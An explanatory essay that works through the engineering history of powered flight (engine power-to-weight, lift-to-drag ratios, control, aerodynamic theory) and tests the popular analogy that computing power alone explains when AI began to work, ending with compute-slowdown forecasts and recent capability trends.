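Most of the figures for the Wrights' aircraft of 1903, the Flyer, come from the brothers themselves. Orville and Wilbur Wright, in *The Early History of the Airplane*, give its weight with the pilot as about 750 pounds and the efficiency of its propellers as 66 percent. *1903 Wright Propellers* gives the speed they designed it for as 24 miles per hour, or 35.2 feet per second. The lift-to-drag ratio has to come from their glider of 1902, for which Kochersberger, in *Reflections on the Wright Experience*, a set of slides on reproductions of the Wrights' aircraft, gives a value of 7. Then

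$$P = \frac{750 \times 35.2}{7 \times 0.66} \approx 5{,}700\ \text{foot-pounds per second} \approx 10.4\ \text{horsepower}.$$

The engine gave 16 horsepower for a few seconds after starting but only 12 once it had run for a minute, which left little power to spare.

The first flight had even less power to spare. At the Flyer's airspeed of just over 45 feet per second, the formula gives 13.3 horsepower, more than the engine could sustain. The Flyer's lift-to-drag ratio was probably a little better than the glider's, since a ratio of 8 lowers the requirement to 11.6 horsepower. In 1908 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out similar numbers for a later Wright machine. *Frederick W. Lanchester and Aerodynamics* (Cummings, 2024) reprints them as 1,100 pounds of weight and 140 pounds of thrust, a ratio of 7.9. The Flyer also stayed within a few feet of the ground, where its wings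 gave more lift.

The formula shows how far better wings and better engines can replace each other. The Wrights' glider of 1901 had a lift-to-drag ratio of only 5, and they reckoned that their propellers were about a third more efficient than those of earlier builders, which must therefore have managed about 50 percent. For a 750-pound aircraft at 24 miles per hour, the choices look like this:

| Lift-to-drag ratio | Propeller efficiency | Engine power needed |
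|---|---|---|
| 7 | 66% | 10.4 hp |
| 7 | 50% | 13.7 hp |
| 5 | 66% | 14.5 hp |
| 5 | 50% | 19.2 hp |

Two years of work on wings and propellers therefore cut the power the Wrights needed by almost half. A 20-horsepower engine no heavier than theirs would have achieved the same result without that work.

### From steam to petrol

Because of that condition, engineers compare aircraft engines by power-to-weight ratio, which the table gives in horsepower per 100 pounds. The two figures for 1809 are Cayley's estimates, and those for the Wright engines come mostly from Hobbs's *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (1971).

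| Engine | Horsepower | Weight in pounds | Horsepower per 100 pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley's steam engine, with coal and water, 1809 | 1 | 153–163 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Engine burning oil of tar, 1809 | 1 | 50 | 2 |
| The Wrights' request to manufacturers, 1902 | 8 | 200 | 4 |
| The Wrights' own engine, 1903 | 12 | 140–180 | 6.7–8.6 |
| Samuel Langley's engine, 1903 | 52 | 151 | 34 |
| The Wrights' six-cylinder engine, 1911–1915 | 50–75 | 265–300 | 17–28 |

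The oil-of-tar engine was an early internal combustion engine. Its makers showed it working to several engineers, then gave it up because its fuel cost about eight times as much as a steam engine's. In an aircraft that performed as well as Cayley's real glider, the engine would have lifted only roughly its own weight.

Steam engines improved greatly during the century. In the early 1890s Hiram Maxim, a wealthy inventor, built a steam-powered machine that weighed 8,000 pounds. According to Wilbur Wright, it lifted itself off the ground in 1893 and reached 30 to 40 miles per hour, then "came to grief in an accidental free flight" because its operators could not balance or steer it. Such a machine would have needed about 300 horsepower at 35 miles per hour, assuming a lift-to-drag ratio of 5 and propellers that were 50 percent efficient, both of which are guesses. Maxim gave up after spending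 \$100,000. The French government paid for a machine by Clément Ader, which the Wrights also list as a failure.

Maxim's experiment suggests that someone with enough money could buy enough power ten years before the first flight. Wilbur Wright drew that conclusion in a lecture to engineers in Chicago in September 1901. He divided the problem into wings, power, and balance and steering, said that people had more or less solved the first two, and called every difficulty except balance minor. He was also justifying his own research, so he had some reason to play down the engine.

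Langley's engine is a stronger example. Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had flown steam-powered models and was building a full-size version for the US government. In 1900 his engineer, Charles Manly, asked European firms for a 12-horsepower engine weighing less than 100 kilograms, and they told him it was impossible. Manly then built one himself. *Fabricated-steel engine construction*, a note on a website about racing engines, gives its weight as 151 pounds and reports that it ran at 52 horsepower for ten hours in a 1904 test. Those figures give it four to five times the power-to-weight ratio of the Wrights' engine. Even if cooling water and accessories brought it up to 200 pounds, its ratio would still have been nearly four times that of the Wrights' engine at 180 pounds. Hobbs writes that nobody improved on Manly's engine for many years.

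Langley's aircraft failed anyway. On 7 October 1903 it caught on its launching gear and fell into the Potomac River, and on 8 December it broke up in the air, as Monash University recounts. Manly, who was also the pilot, survived both accidents. The Wrights flew nine days after the second accident.

The aircraft never flew long enough for anyone to learn whether Manly could control it, so this story doesn't quite show that control mattered more than power, even though people often use it that way. It does show that an outstanding engine could not make up for an airframe that failed at launch. Engineers have since suspected that the wings were so flexible that they twisted until they broke. Maxim's accident is better evidence about control, although the account used here is Wilbur Wright's.

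### What the Wrights had to find out

The Wrights began with gliders because they thought it wasteful to put expensive machinery on "wings which no one knew how to manage". They estimated that Otto Lilienthal, the German pioneer whose death in 1896 drew them to the subject, had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. They compared this to riding a bicycle through a crowded city after five hours of practice, done ten seconds at a time.

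Lilienthal had balanced by shifting his body. The Wrights doubted that this would work for larger machines, since the pilot's weight stays the same while the force of a gust grows with the size of the wings. Their gliders had wings that the pilot could twist, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and rose. A movable surface in front controlled climbing and diving. In 1901 they discovered that the steeper wing could drop instead of rising, because its extra drag slowed it down. A fixed fin at the back made this worse. They solved the problem with a movable rudder linked to the twisting, and their 1902 glider was the first they could control in all three directions. That autumn they made nearly 1,000 glides with it, some of more than 600 feet.

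They also found that they could not trust the published figures for lift. According to their calculations, the 1901 glider should have held up 240 pounds in a wind of 17 miles per hour with its wings at 3 degrees. It would not even hold up its own 100 pounds. Wilbur Wright identified several errors. Their wind gauge read nearly 15 percent too high, and lift depends on the square of the wind speed. Lilienthal's figure for a curved wing at 3 degrees was nearly 50 percent too high. The third error was in Smeaton's coefficient, the number $k$ in the standard formula for the pressure of wind on a flat surface facing it,

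$$p = k\,V^2,$$

where $p$ is in pounds per square foot and $V$ in miles per hour. Engineers had used $k = 0.005$ since the eighteenth century, and Wilbur Wright thought that this was at least 20 percent too high. Because the three errors multiply, the true lift would be

$$\frac{1}{1.15^2} \times \frac{1}{1.5} \times \frac{1}{1.2} \approx 0.42$$

of the calculated lift. The two wings, one above the other, also interfered with each other slightly, which helps to explain why the Wrights measured only about a third.

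Cayley had already found the error in Smeaton's coefficient. His 1809 paper reported that a square foot of surface met a resistance of one pound at 23.6 feet per second, or 16.1 miles per hour, which makes $k$ about 0.0039. Smeaton's experiments had put the speed at 21 feet per second. A value consistent with Wilbur Wright's correction had therefore been in print for 92 years, while aircraft builders kept using the old one. Someone only had to repeat the measurement and persuade others to believe it, and neither an engine nor a more advanced theory could have helped with that.

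The brothers then built a wind tunnel. Kochersberger writes that they tested more than 200 wing shapes in it. They tabulated the forces on nearly 50 of them at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2.5 degrees. They used the results to design the longer, narrower wings of the 1902 glider, which raised the lift-to-drag ratio from 5 to 7.

The Wrights had hoped to borrow a propeller theory from shipbuilders, but after a century of marine propellers the shipbuilders had only rules of thumb. The brothers worked out their own theory over several months of argument. They treated each blade as a wing that travels in a spiral and pulls forward instead of up, so they could use their wind-tunnel tables to design it.

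The engine took much less time. Most of the manufacturers the Wrights wrote to said they were too busy, so the brothers designed a four-cylinder engine themselves. Their mechanic, Charles Taylor, machined it, and six weeks after starting they had it running on a test stand. Orville Wright later judged that it gave less than half the power a motor of its size should have produced. The brothers had previously built one motor, for their workshop, and their bicycle business brought in at most about \$3,000 a year, according to Hobbs.

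The Flyer was hard to fly. Kochersberger describes the reproduction as unstable, with a tendency to pitch up and down that kept the pilot very busy. In one simulated flight, the front control surface moved about twice a second. The Wrights could manage the Flyer because they had practised on gliders, but their longest flight on 17 December still lasted only 59 seconds. They did not fully solve the problem of turning safely until September 1905.

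### The theory that came afterwards

"Theory" could mean Cayley's list of what an aeroplane needs, which was sound, or a mathematical account of why wings lift and what causes drag. Very little of the mathematical theory existed in 1903, and some of that was wrong.

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert showed that a body moving steadily through an ideal, frictionless fluid would meet no drag. The fluid closes up behind the body and pushes it forward exactly as hard as the fluid in front pushes it back. Real bodies do meet drag, so the result did not help anyone designing an aircraft.

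Another common theory held that the force on a tilted surface varies with the square of the sine of its angle. At 6 degrees that comes to

$$(\sin 6^\circ)^2 \approx 0.011$$

of the force on the same surface facing the wind. Experiments by the French Academy had found 0.4, about 37 times as much. A designer who believed the theory would have expected to need wings 37 times as large. Cayley called it "of no use" and relied on the measurements. Langley complained much later that respected writers had used established theory to conclude that mechanical flight was practically impossible, so anyone who waited for the theorists' approval would have had a reason not to try.

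Langley's own theory was wrong in the other direction. He claimed that the faster an aircraft flies, the less power it needs, because a faster wing can meet the air at a smaller angle. Lanchester pointed out that he had ignored the friction of the air on the surface. Drag has one part that grows with the square of the speed and another that shrinks with it:

$$D = a v^2 + \frac{b}{v^2}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given aircraft. Drag is lowest at the speed where the two parts are equal. Above that speed, drag rises, and the power needed rises even faster.

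The modern theory of lift is based on circulation. Air flows faster over a wing than under it, and mathematicians can treat this as a steady stream with a second flow turning around the wing. If $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ the speed of the aircraft and $\Gamma$ the strength of the turning flow, each foot of a long wing produces a lift of

$$\rho\,v\,\Gamma.$$

Martin Kutta in Germany published a version of this in 1902 and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia in 1906. Lanchester had described the idea in a lecture in 1894. Cummings says that the Physical Society in London rejected his paper, which did not appear until 1907, as part of a book. Cummings offers several possible reasons, including Lanchester's private vocabulary, his lack of mathematics and the absence of any accepted theory for referees to compare it with.

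Ludwig Prandtl made the matching advance on drag in 1904, when he introduced the idea of the boundary layer, a thin layer of air next to the surface. Friction matters mainly inside this layer, and outside it the air behaves almost like d'Alembert's ideal fluid. This explained how the old mathematics could be correct and still give no drag.

Only Kutta's paper came out before the first flight, and there is no sign that it influenced the Wrights. The brothers said they had read Lilienthal, Langley, Louis Mouillard and Octave Chanute, who were experimenters and historians of experiments. Wilbur Wright was no more interested in such theory after the flight than before it. When Lanchester sent him a lecture in December 1908, he replied that they disagreed too much to settle things by talking and that he would "let the truth make itself apparent in actual practice".

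The theory paid off later. In 1912 and 1913, wing sections that Lanchester had designed from his calculations reached a lift-to-drag ratio of 17 in Prandtl's wind tunnel, about 10 percent better than any other model tested there until then. (A whole aircraft does much worse than a model wing, so this is not comparable with the Flyer's 7 or 8.)

### What was missing in 1810, 1890 and 1903

In 1810 no engine was powerful enough for its weight to make flight possible, and nothing else could have made up for that. Even if Cayley had been given the Flyer's wings, controls and propellers, a 180-pound steam engine of his design would have produced only a little over one horsepower, and the aircraft needed more than ten. To fly at 24 miles per hour with that engine, the Flyer would have needed a lift-to-drag ratio above 60. Better wings can make up for a power shortfall of a factor of two, which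 the Wrights faced, but not a factor of nine.

Besides an engine, Cayley lacked an efficient propeller, tables for curved wings and a practised pilot, but none of these had to wait for an engine. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission reports that one of his gliders carried his coachman 900 feet across a valley in 1853 before it crashed. The Wrights' gliders were made of wood, cloth and wire, and their wind tunnel was modest, so somebody could probably have done much of their research on balance and lift decades earlier. Cayley complained in 1809 that one person with other things to do could not make enough progress, and hoped that others would join in. Few did, perhaps because gliding seemed pointless with no engine in sight. If so, the lack of an engine indirectly held back the rest of the work.

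Maxim's machine shows that steam could provide enough power for flight by 1893, but only the rich or a government could afford it. Small petrol engines were probably not yet good enough. If European firms really could not offer 12 horsepower in less than 220 pounds in 1900, then the kind of engine the Flyer needed was only just becoming possible. Wilbur Wright, however, said in 1901 that several builders had made motors weighing 9 pounds per horsepower, about half the weight per horsepower that the firms had refused to promise. He may have meant experimental engines that nobody could order. On either account, an affordable engine arrived only a few years before the first flight, so the engine still mattered until shortly before 1903. But Maxim had enough power and could not control his machine, so for anyone with his budget the limiting input was control.

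In 1903 the Wrights had a poor engine, while Langley had the best in the world for its weight. The Wrights succeeded because they had reliable measurements, an efficient propeller, a way to control the aircraft and experience from hundreds of glides. They flew without the mathematical theory of lift, which Langley also lacked.

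## Does the history of flight support the argument about AI?

The comparison between AI and flight has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People had a sound theory of the aeroplane about a century before anyone flew one.
2. They lacked only an engine with enough power for its weight, and flight followed soon after that engine arrived.
3. Machine learning was in the same position until recently, with computing power in place of the engine.
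4. Therefore the arrival of enough computing power explains when AI began to work.

The history only partly supports the first two premises. Cayley knew what an aeroplane needed but could not explain lift. No engine of 1810 could have powered an aeroplane, but Maxim had enough power in the 1890s and still could not control his machine. The two most detailed versions of the comparison avoid some of these problems because they focus less on theory and more on power.

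### "With enough power anything will fly"

In the 1970s, Moravec compared AI with powered flight to argue for faster computers. He wrote that flight without enough power for the weight is "heartbreakingly difficult", citing Langley's steam-powered aircraft and attempts at human-powered flight, but that with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. He thought engineers could best refine their aerodynamics after some experience with poor aeroplanes, and that designing the ideal aeroplane from first principles would be slow. In his view, AI researchers were making this mistake by looking for clever methods that would run on weak computers.

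Moravec expected power to come first and better theory to follow from experiments with bad machines, which is almost the reverse of the popular argument that the theory is finished and only the machine is missing. His view fits aviation fairly well, since most of the mathematics of lift and drag came after 1903 or had no influence on the Wrights. But Langley is a poor example, because his full-size aircraft failed even though its engine had the best power-to-weight ratio in the world. The shingle is also misleading, because enough power would get it into the air but wouldn't control where it went. Maxim's machine had much the same problem.

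Moravec also pointed out that birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people flew. He thought animals had likewise shown that intelligence was possible, since it had evolved separately in vertebrates and molluscs from an ancestor with only a primitive nerve net. One of his examples was an octopus that worked out how to uncork a fishbowl to reach the lobster inside. This separate evolution is good evidence that some intelligence is not extraordinarily hard to produce, but weaker evidence about human-level intelligence, which seems to have evolved only once.

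### Bird muscle as a milestone

In January 2021, Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* turned the comparison into a forecast, using two imaginary speakers. Shorty expects human-level AI within a few years of developers being able to train a neural network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. Longs objects that brains differ from neural networks in ways nobody understands. Brains learn from less data, for instance, and evolution needed billions of generations to produce them.

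The speakers then repeat the argument, this time about flight in the late 1800s. Shorty expects flying machines soon after engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Longs replies that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing.

Kokotajlo had an assistant collect data on the power and weight of historical engines. Their power-to-weight ratio rose over time, and powered flight was achieved at about the point where it matched that of bird muscle. He concluded that the decade in which the aeroplane was invented depended on engines, while who invented it depended on insight and experiment.

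He mainly disputes the argument that AI must be far off because the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient. He argues that evolution would have produced such a brain even if a simple network ten times its size could do the same job, because a bigger brain uses more energy and makes birth harder. A list of the brain's unexplained features is therefore almost no evidence about AI. A serious objection would have to show that AI needs a particular feature and that developers won't find a way to provide it soon after they have enough computing power.

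Figures for flight support him on this point. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares how far animals and machines carry a given mass per unit of energy. A wandering albatross scores about 2.2 kilogram-metres per joule and the Wright Flyer about 0.042, so the Flyer flew despite being roughly 50 times less efficient.

Kokotajlo calls the case of flight "weak evidence" for his milestone, which seems right.

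### Control, missing engines and a single case

Ader, Maxim and Langley put power first and lost to the Wrights, who had a mediocre engine and spent years on wings and control. This is the obvious objection to the argument, but Kokotajlo has a fair reply, which is to separate the question of which inventor succeeded from the question of which decade it happened in. He adds that in 1895 someone could have made a plausible case that the problem of control would delay flight for a long time, and would have been wrong. The Wrights had a controllable glider by 1902, less than ten years after Maxim's machine left the ground.

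The Wrights solved most of the control problem on gliders, so the history of flight doesn't show that the engine made control possible. Engines may have helped indirectly, by making gliding seem worth the trouble. If so, flight suggests that once the main obstacle to solving a problem is nearly gone, progress on the rest can follow quickly because more people start to work on it.

Kokotajlo also suggests that much stronger engines would eventually have made flight easy even without the Wrights' insights. He argues that an engine a hundred times more powerful for its weight would allow very crude designs, such as a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity. This example weakens his argument, because a low centre of gravity does not keep such a craft upright, as he later acknowledged. Extra power compensates for bad wings much more easily than for bad control.

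Kokotajlo acknowledges gaps in his engine data. The search concentrated on engines from before 1910, and his assistant could not find power or weight figures for many of them. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, so the engines themselves had a higher power-to-weight ratio than the graph suggests, perhaps twice as high. The figure for bird muscle comes from one species, but he argues that the graph would look much the same if the average bird's muscles were twice or half as powerful.

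The graph might, but the date would not. Between Cayley's steam engine of 1809 and the Wrights' engine of 1903, power-to-weight rose from about 0.65 to about 7.5 horsepower per 100 pounds. At that average rate, a doubling takes

$$94 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(7.5/0.65)} \approx 27\ \text{years}.$$

Engines improved faster after 1903, and at the pace of the Wrights' own later engines, a doubling took only about six years. If the milestone is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast could therefore shift by anywhere from six years to a generation, which matters for a claim about decades.

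Kokotajlo says that he guessed the result before collecting the data, which makes it less likely that he searched for a measure that fitted. But he already knew when people first flew, so this was not a forecast. Another measure would have given a very different date. On mass carried per unit of energy, the albatross still beats every machine in AI Impacts' comparison except the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone that beats it by a factor of 50. The monarch butterfly flies about 200 times as far as the drone per unit of energy.

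The best remedy would be more cases, as Kokotajlo says. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* sets out a suitable study. It lists 32 problems that both evolution and engineers have faced, including swimming, detecting light and storing energy. For each one, the researchers planned to ask how long engineers took to go from half of evolution's performance to matching it and then doubling it, and how similar the designs were. The project has no overall results yet. Nuclear fusion may be a case that went differently from flight. Laboratories have made plasma hotter than the centre of the sun, but nobody has a fusion power station. (The comparison is loose, because a power station has to do something the sun does not, which is to produce a lot of energy from a small volume.)

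### Flying on a third of a horsepower

Human-powered flight suggests that flying doesn't require matching the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Kokotajlo estimates that the muscles of a fit person at peak effort have about a tenth of that ratio, yet people have flown by pedalling.

On 23 August 1977 the cyclist Bryan Allen pedalled the Gossamer Condor 1.35 miles over Shafter, California, in 7 minutes and 27.5 seconds. Smithsonian magazine's *Happy Anniversary* gives its wingspan as 96 feet and its main materials as Mylar (a thin plastic film), cardboard and Styrofoam. Lemelson-MIT's *Paul MacCready*, a profile of the project's leader, describes this as the first sustained, controlled, human-powered flight by a heavier-than-air craft. The flight won a prize first offered in 1959. The version of Moravec's essay dated 1978 still uses human-powered flight as an example of how difficult a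 task is with too little power.

Lambie, a member of the team, tells the story in *Gossamer Condor* (1978). MacCready had calculated that an ordinary hang glider needs 3 horsepower to stay up, but that one with a 90-foot span and the same weight would need only 0.3. Much of the saving comes from flying slowly. Lift grows with the area of the wing and the square of the speed, so nine times the area holds up the same weight at a third of the speed. By the power equation, flying at a third of the speed takes a third of the power if the lift-to-drag ratio stays the same, and the rest of the saving has to come from lower drag.

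The finished aircraft weighed about 220 pounds with its pilot, cruised at about 10 miles per hour (14.7 feet per second) and needed 0.35 horsepower in level flight. Lambie gives its lift-to-drag ratio as about 10, but that doesn't fit his other figures. Even with a perfect propeller, they imply a ratio of

$$\frac{220 \times 14.7}{0.35 \times 550} \approx 17.$$

The lower figure may belong to an earlier version. Either way, the Condor flew with a ratio much lower than 30, the minimum given in earlier studies of human-powered aircraft.

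The Condor used 0.16 horsepower for every 100 pounds of total weight and the Flyer used 1.6, so better design and materials had cut the power needed tenfold. At the Condor's rate, Cayley's one-horsepower steam engine could have held up about 630 pounds, four times its own weight. It was much too weak for an aircraft like the Flyer, but it could in principle have carried a pilot slowly in an enormous aircraft of plastic film and thin aluminium tubing. Nobody had those materials in 1810, so the engine was still the obstacle then. The power that flight requires depends on what else engineers know and can buy. The bird-muscle line is roughly the power they needed with the wood, cloth and wings of 1903.

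The Condor doesn't show that power was unimportant, though. It flew 74 years after the Flyer, and its designers could draw on the aeronautical research done in between, as well as computer programs that compared wings and propellers in seconds. This fits Moravec's prediction that crude, powerful machines would come first and efficient ones later. The Condor was also barely practical. In early tests, a wind of 2 to 4 miles per hour limited flights to 30 or 40 seconds, and turbulence from a crop-dusting plane once folded its wings.

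In this project too, control was a harder problem than power. An early version flew for two and a half minutes but could not complete a turn. Banking meant moving about 600 pounds of surrounding air as well as the aircraft, and ordinary controls were too weak at that speed. After months of failed rudders and flaps, the team solved the problem by twisting the inner wing to a steeper angle in turns, the opposite of normal practice. *Gossamer Condor*, an account from MacCready's company, AeroVironment, credits his decision to build an aircraft that the team could rebuild in hours instead of months. Fast rebuilding allowed more trials in the time available, which is also what Moravec wanted from faster computers.

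### Where power and computation behave alike

The two histories are most alike in that better design can reduce the need for engine power or compute. Doubling an aircraft's lift-to-drag ratio halves the power it needs, and doubling a training method's compute-equivalent gain halves the compute needed for the same performance. Whether an old aircraft or AI system had enough power therefore depends on its particular design.

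AI research has also had a failure like Langley's, in which more power was available but the design could not use it. When Coates and colleagues used 64 GPUs to train a network six times larger than their previous one, it recognised faces and cats less accurately.

An aircraft needs its power all at once, whereas a computer with half the speed can finish the same training run in twice the time. Slow hardware rules out a training run only when the wait would be years or centuries. Training also has no single compute threshold comparable to the power an aircraft needs to take off. A language model trained with less compute is just somewhat worse at predicting text. Some abilities do appear quite suddenly as models grow, but different abilities appear at different amounts of compute.

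Another difference makes computing power more important to AI than engines were to flight. The Wrights could do most of their experiments without an engine, because wind and gravity kept their gliders up. AI researchers have no real equivalent, because they have to train something to find out whether a training method works, and that takes computing power. Small trials can mislead, as when Karpathy's miniature Transformer performed worse than a design from 1989. The usual comparison leaves out this need for computing power in experiments, although it is probably the best reason to think that slow computers delayed AI's methods as well as its results.

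### What would count as flying

Engineers can write down what an aircraft must do. The Kremer prize, which the Condor won, required flying a figure of eight around two markers half a mile apart and clearing a ten-foot barrier at the start and finish. Nobody has agreed on a test of this kind for general intelligence.

*Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) disputes the common remark that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. It notes that aviation's pioneers did study birds, and that modern engineers are not seeking "bird-level" flight, whereas many AI researchers do want human-level intelligence. Anyone who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would be wise to study birds closely. *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (George, 2019) warns that a researcher who ignores birds and invents their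 own measure of flight may end up building a catapult.

A catapult gets things into the air, so someone who tested only for height or distance might call it a success. Tests of AI have had a similar problem. Chess seemed to require general intelligence until Deep Blue won at chess and could do nothing else. The problem also affects Kokotajlo's comparison, because the Flyer matched bird muscle but came nowhere near matching birds. Its AI equivalent might be a system that is useful but well below human level in many ways. Kokotajlo accepts this, and says AI could transform the world while remaining inferior to people in some respects. But people can still disagree about which system was AI's first flight, and therefore about how long it took after the computing power arrived.

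No one can calculate how much computing power general intelligence needs, either. The Wrights could estimate the engine power they needed from weight, speed and drag before they built the engine. Kokotajlo's milestone is a brain-sized network trained for a human lifetime, but he deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined. The table shows three ways to define them, taking a lifetime of learning as 30 years, or about $9.5 \times 10^8$ seconds.

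| Interpretation | Requirement | When developers reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain's speed, kept up for 30 years | about $10^{23}$ FLOP | 2020, with GPT-3 |
| A network 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, trained on ten inputs a second for 30 years | about $10^{25}$ FLOP | 2023, with GPT-4 |
| The same network, judged by its number of parameters | 175 trillion parameters | Not with a trillion parameters, which is 175 times too few |

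The factor of 1,000 comes from Kokotajlo's remark that the largest network of the time was a thousandth of the size of the brain, if he meant GPT-3. The ten inputs a second are Moravec's figure for the eye. The second estimate then follows from the usual rule:

$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{14}) \times (9.5 \times 10^9) \approx 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

These are rough guesses, and other choices would widen the range of answers. Shorty may turn out to be right about AI, but his milestone is too vague to show it. If human-level AI arrived in 2028, readers could place its arrival eight years after the milestone, five years after it, or before it.

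### Building first and explaining later

Aviation and AI both built working machines before they had a theory that could predict how well those machines would work. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that early aircraft designers relied largely on trial and error, that the Wrights improved on this by measuring lift and drag in a wind tunnel, and that a full theory came later. Flight became predictable engineering only after that. They think AI is still far from that stage. Researchers describe finished models in great detail but rarely predict what a model will do. Scaling laws, which predict loss, are a notable exception.

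Scaling laws are similar to the Wrights' tables of lift. Both come from careful measurement and help engineers choose a design within the measured range, but neither explains the cause of the results.

Simon and colleagues see the same order of events in steam engines, which came before the science of thermodynamics and helped to prompt it. Aeroplanes likewise helped to motivate aerodynamic theory, which then led to better aircraft and a better understanding of how birds fly. The researchers expect a theory of neural networks to develop in a similar way and perhaps to explain something about brains.

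This counts against the popular comparison for both flight and AI. Cayley's principles and backpropagation were sound and necessary, but neither was a complete theory that needed only a more powerful machine. Engineers still had to discover a great deal by building things, and those with the most powerful machines did not always make the discoveries.

Writers have drawn other lessons from the same events. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) quotes Russell and Norvig's well-known AI textbook, which says that flight succeeded when the Wrights and others "stopped imitating birds and started using wind tunnels". Russell and Norvig treat the Wrights as an example of learning the principles of flight. Biderman and colleagues use them as an example of measurement getting ahead of theory, while Kokotajlo sees them as the people who happened to be ready when suitable engines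 became available. All three readings are partly true. Flight therefore usefully illustrates how power, design and theory can depend on each other, but the evidence that computing power held AI back has to come from AI itself.

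## Is computing power still what limits AI progress?

AI companies use research compute to train the models they release and to run experiments that look for better ways of training. The usual estimates of training compute cover only the released models, although experiments take far more. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while the rest went to runs that did not directly shape any released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

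Progress in methods therefore depends on compute too. Suppose a company's final run takes $10^{26}$ FLOP and it has nine times as much for experiments. If a convincing test of a new idea takes 1 percent of the compute of the final run, the company can test 900 ideas. If the next final run is ten times larger and the tests have to grow in proportion, the same experimental compute covers only 90 tests, and the company would need ten times as much to keep testing 900.

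If small tests remain good enough, the company can avoid this expense. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute. It probably does for some ideas, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is small in small models and grows with scale.

### A forecast with no researchers in it

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. They measured progress by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, an AI evaluation group where Becker works. A system's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to complete the software tasks at which the system succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading systems doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew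 exponentially.

Their model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon $Y$ depend on effective compute, which is training compute $C$ multiplied by the gain $A$ from better methods:

$$Y = F(AC).$$

The second describes how methods improve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

Here $E$ is experimental compute, $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ measures how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better. Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If methods improve too quickly, the denominator catches up and slows them down, so in the long run the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. Writing $g$ for a growth rate, this means

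$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E.$$

If experimental compute stopped growing, researchers could keep running experiments at the same rate, but each year's improvement would be smaller than the last.

Whitfill and colleagues then assumed that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate $g$, which gives

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent. They estimated $\varepsilon$ at about 0.454, so with the same methods, a model with ten times the training compute can handle tasks about $10^{0.454} \approx 2.8$ times as long. For $\lambda/\beta$ they cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI. By these figures, almost half the benefit of extra compute comes through experiments.

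The formula implies that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the time horizon, which would then double every 14 months instead of every seven. Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its own spending, in which compute grows at about its usual rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. In this forecast, AI that can complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to take place after the slowdown.

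The first equation was tested on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. If $\varepsilon$ is constant, a plot of time horizon against compute should be a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after a correction for how the developers had divided compute between parameters and text. The line levelled off a little at the top. If that levelling is real, slower compute growth causes longer delays, and the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

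This test provides no evidence about the second equation, which includes experiments but not researchers. Whitfill and colleagues adopted it because it was plausible and kept the mathematics simple. They acknowledge that it rules out by assumption a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving AI faster and faster without more compute. Historical data can't settle whether the equation is right, because OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, by about 1.6-fold a year.

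In an appendix they add research labour $L$ to the second equation, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.67 against 0.33 for experimental compute. The growth of the time horizon becomes

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left[\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}(1-\alpha)\right)g + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\alpha\,g_L\right].$$

If compute grows fivefold a year ($g = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$) and staff grows 1.6-fold ($g_L \approx 0.47$), the compute term in the brackets is about 2.11 and the labour term is about 0.30. Halving compute growth lowers the total from 2.41 to 1.36, a drop of 44 percent, while Whitfill and colleagues get about 45 percent. By the same formula, doubling all compute would eventually lengthen the time horizon by about 51 percent, while doubling the staff would lengthen it by only 22 percent, so compute was still the limiting input.

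That calculation treats labour as human staff. If AI systems do part of the research, effective labour can grow much faster than the number of staff. In this formula, effective labour would have to grow about 8.4-fold a year to fully offset a halving of compute growth. No company could hire that fast, but one might reach that rate by improving its AI systems and running more of them.

### Progress after reasoning models

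In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Progress has since been faster on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models were released, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. The highest score in its table is 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

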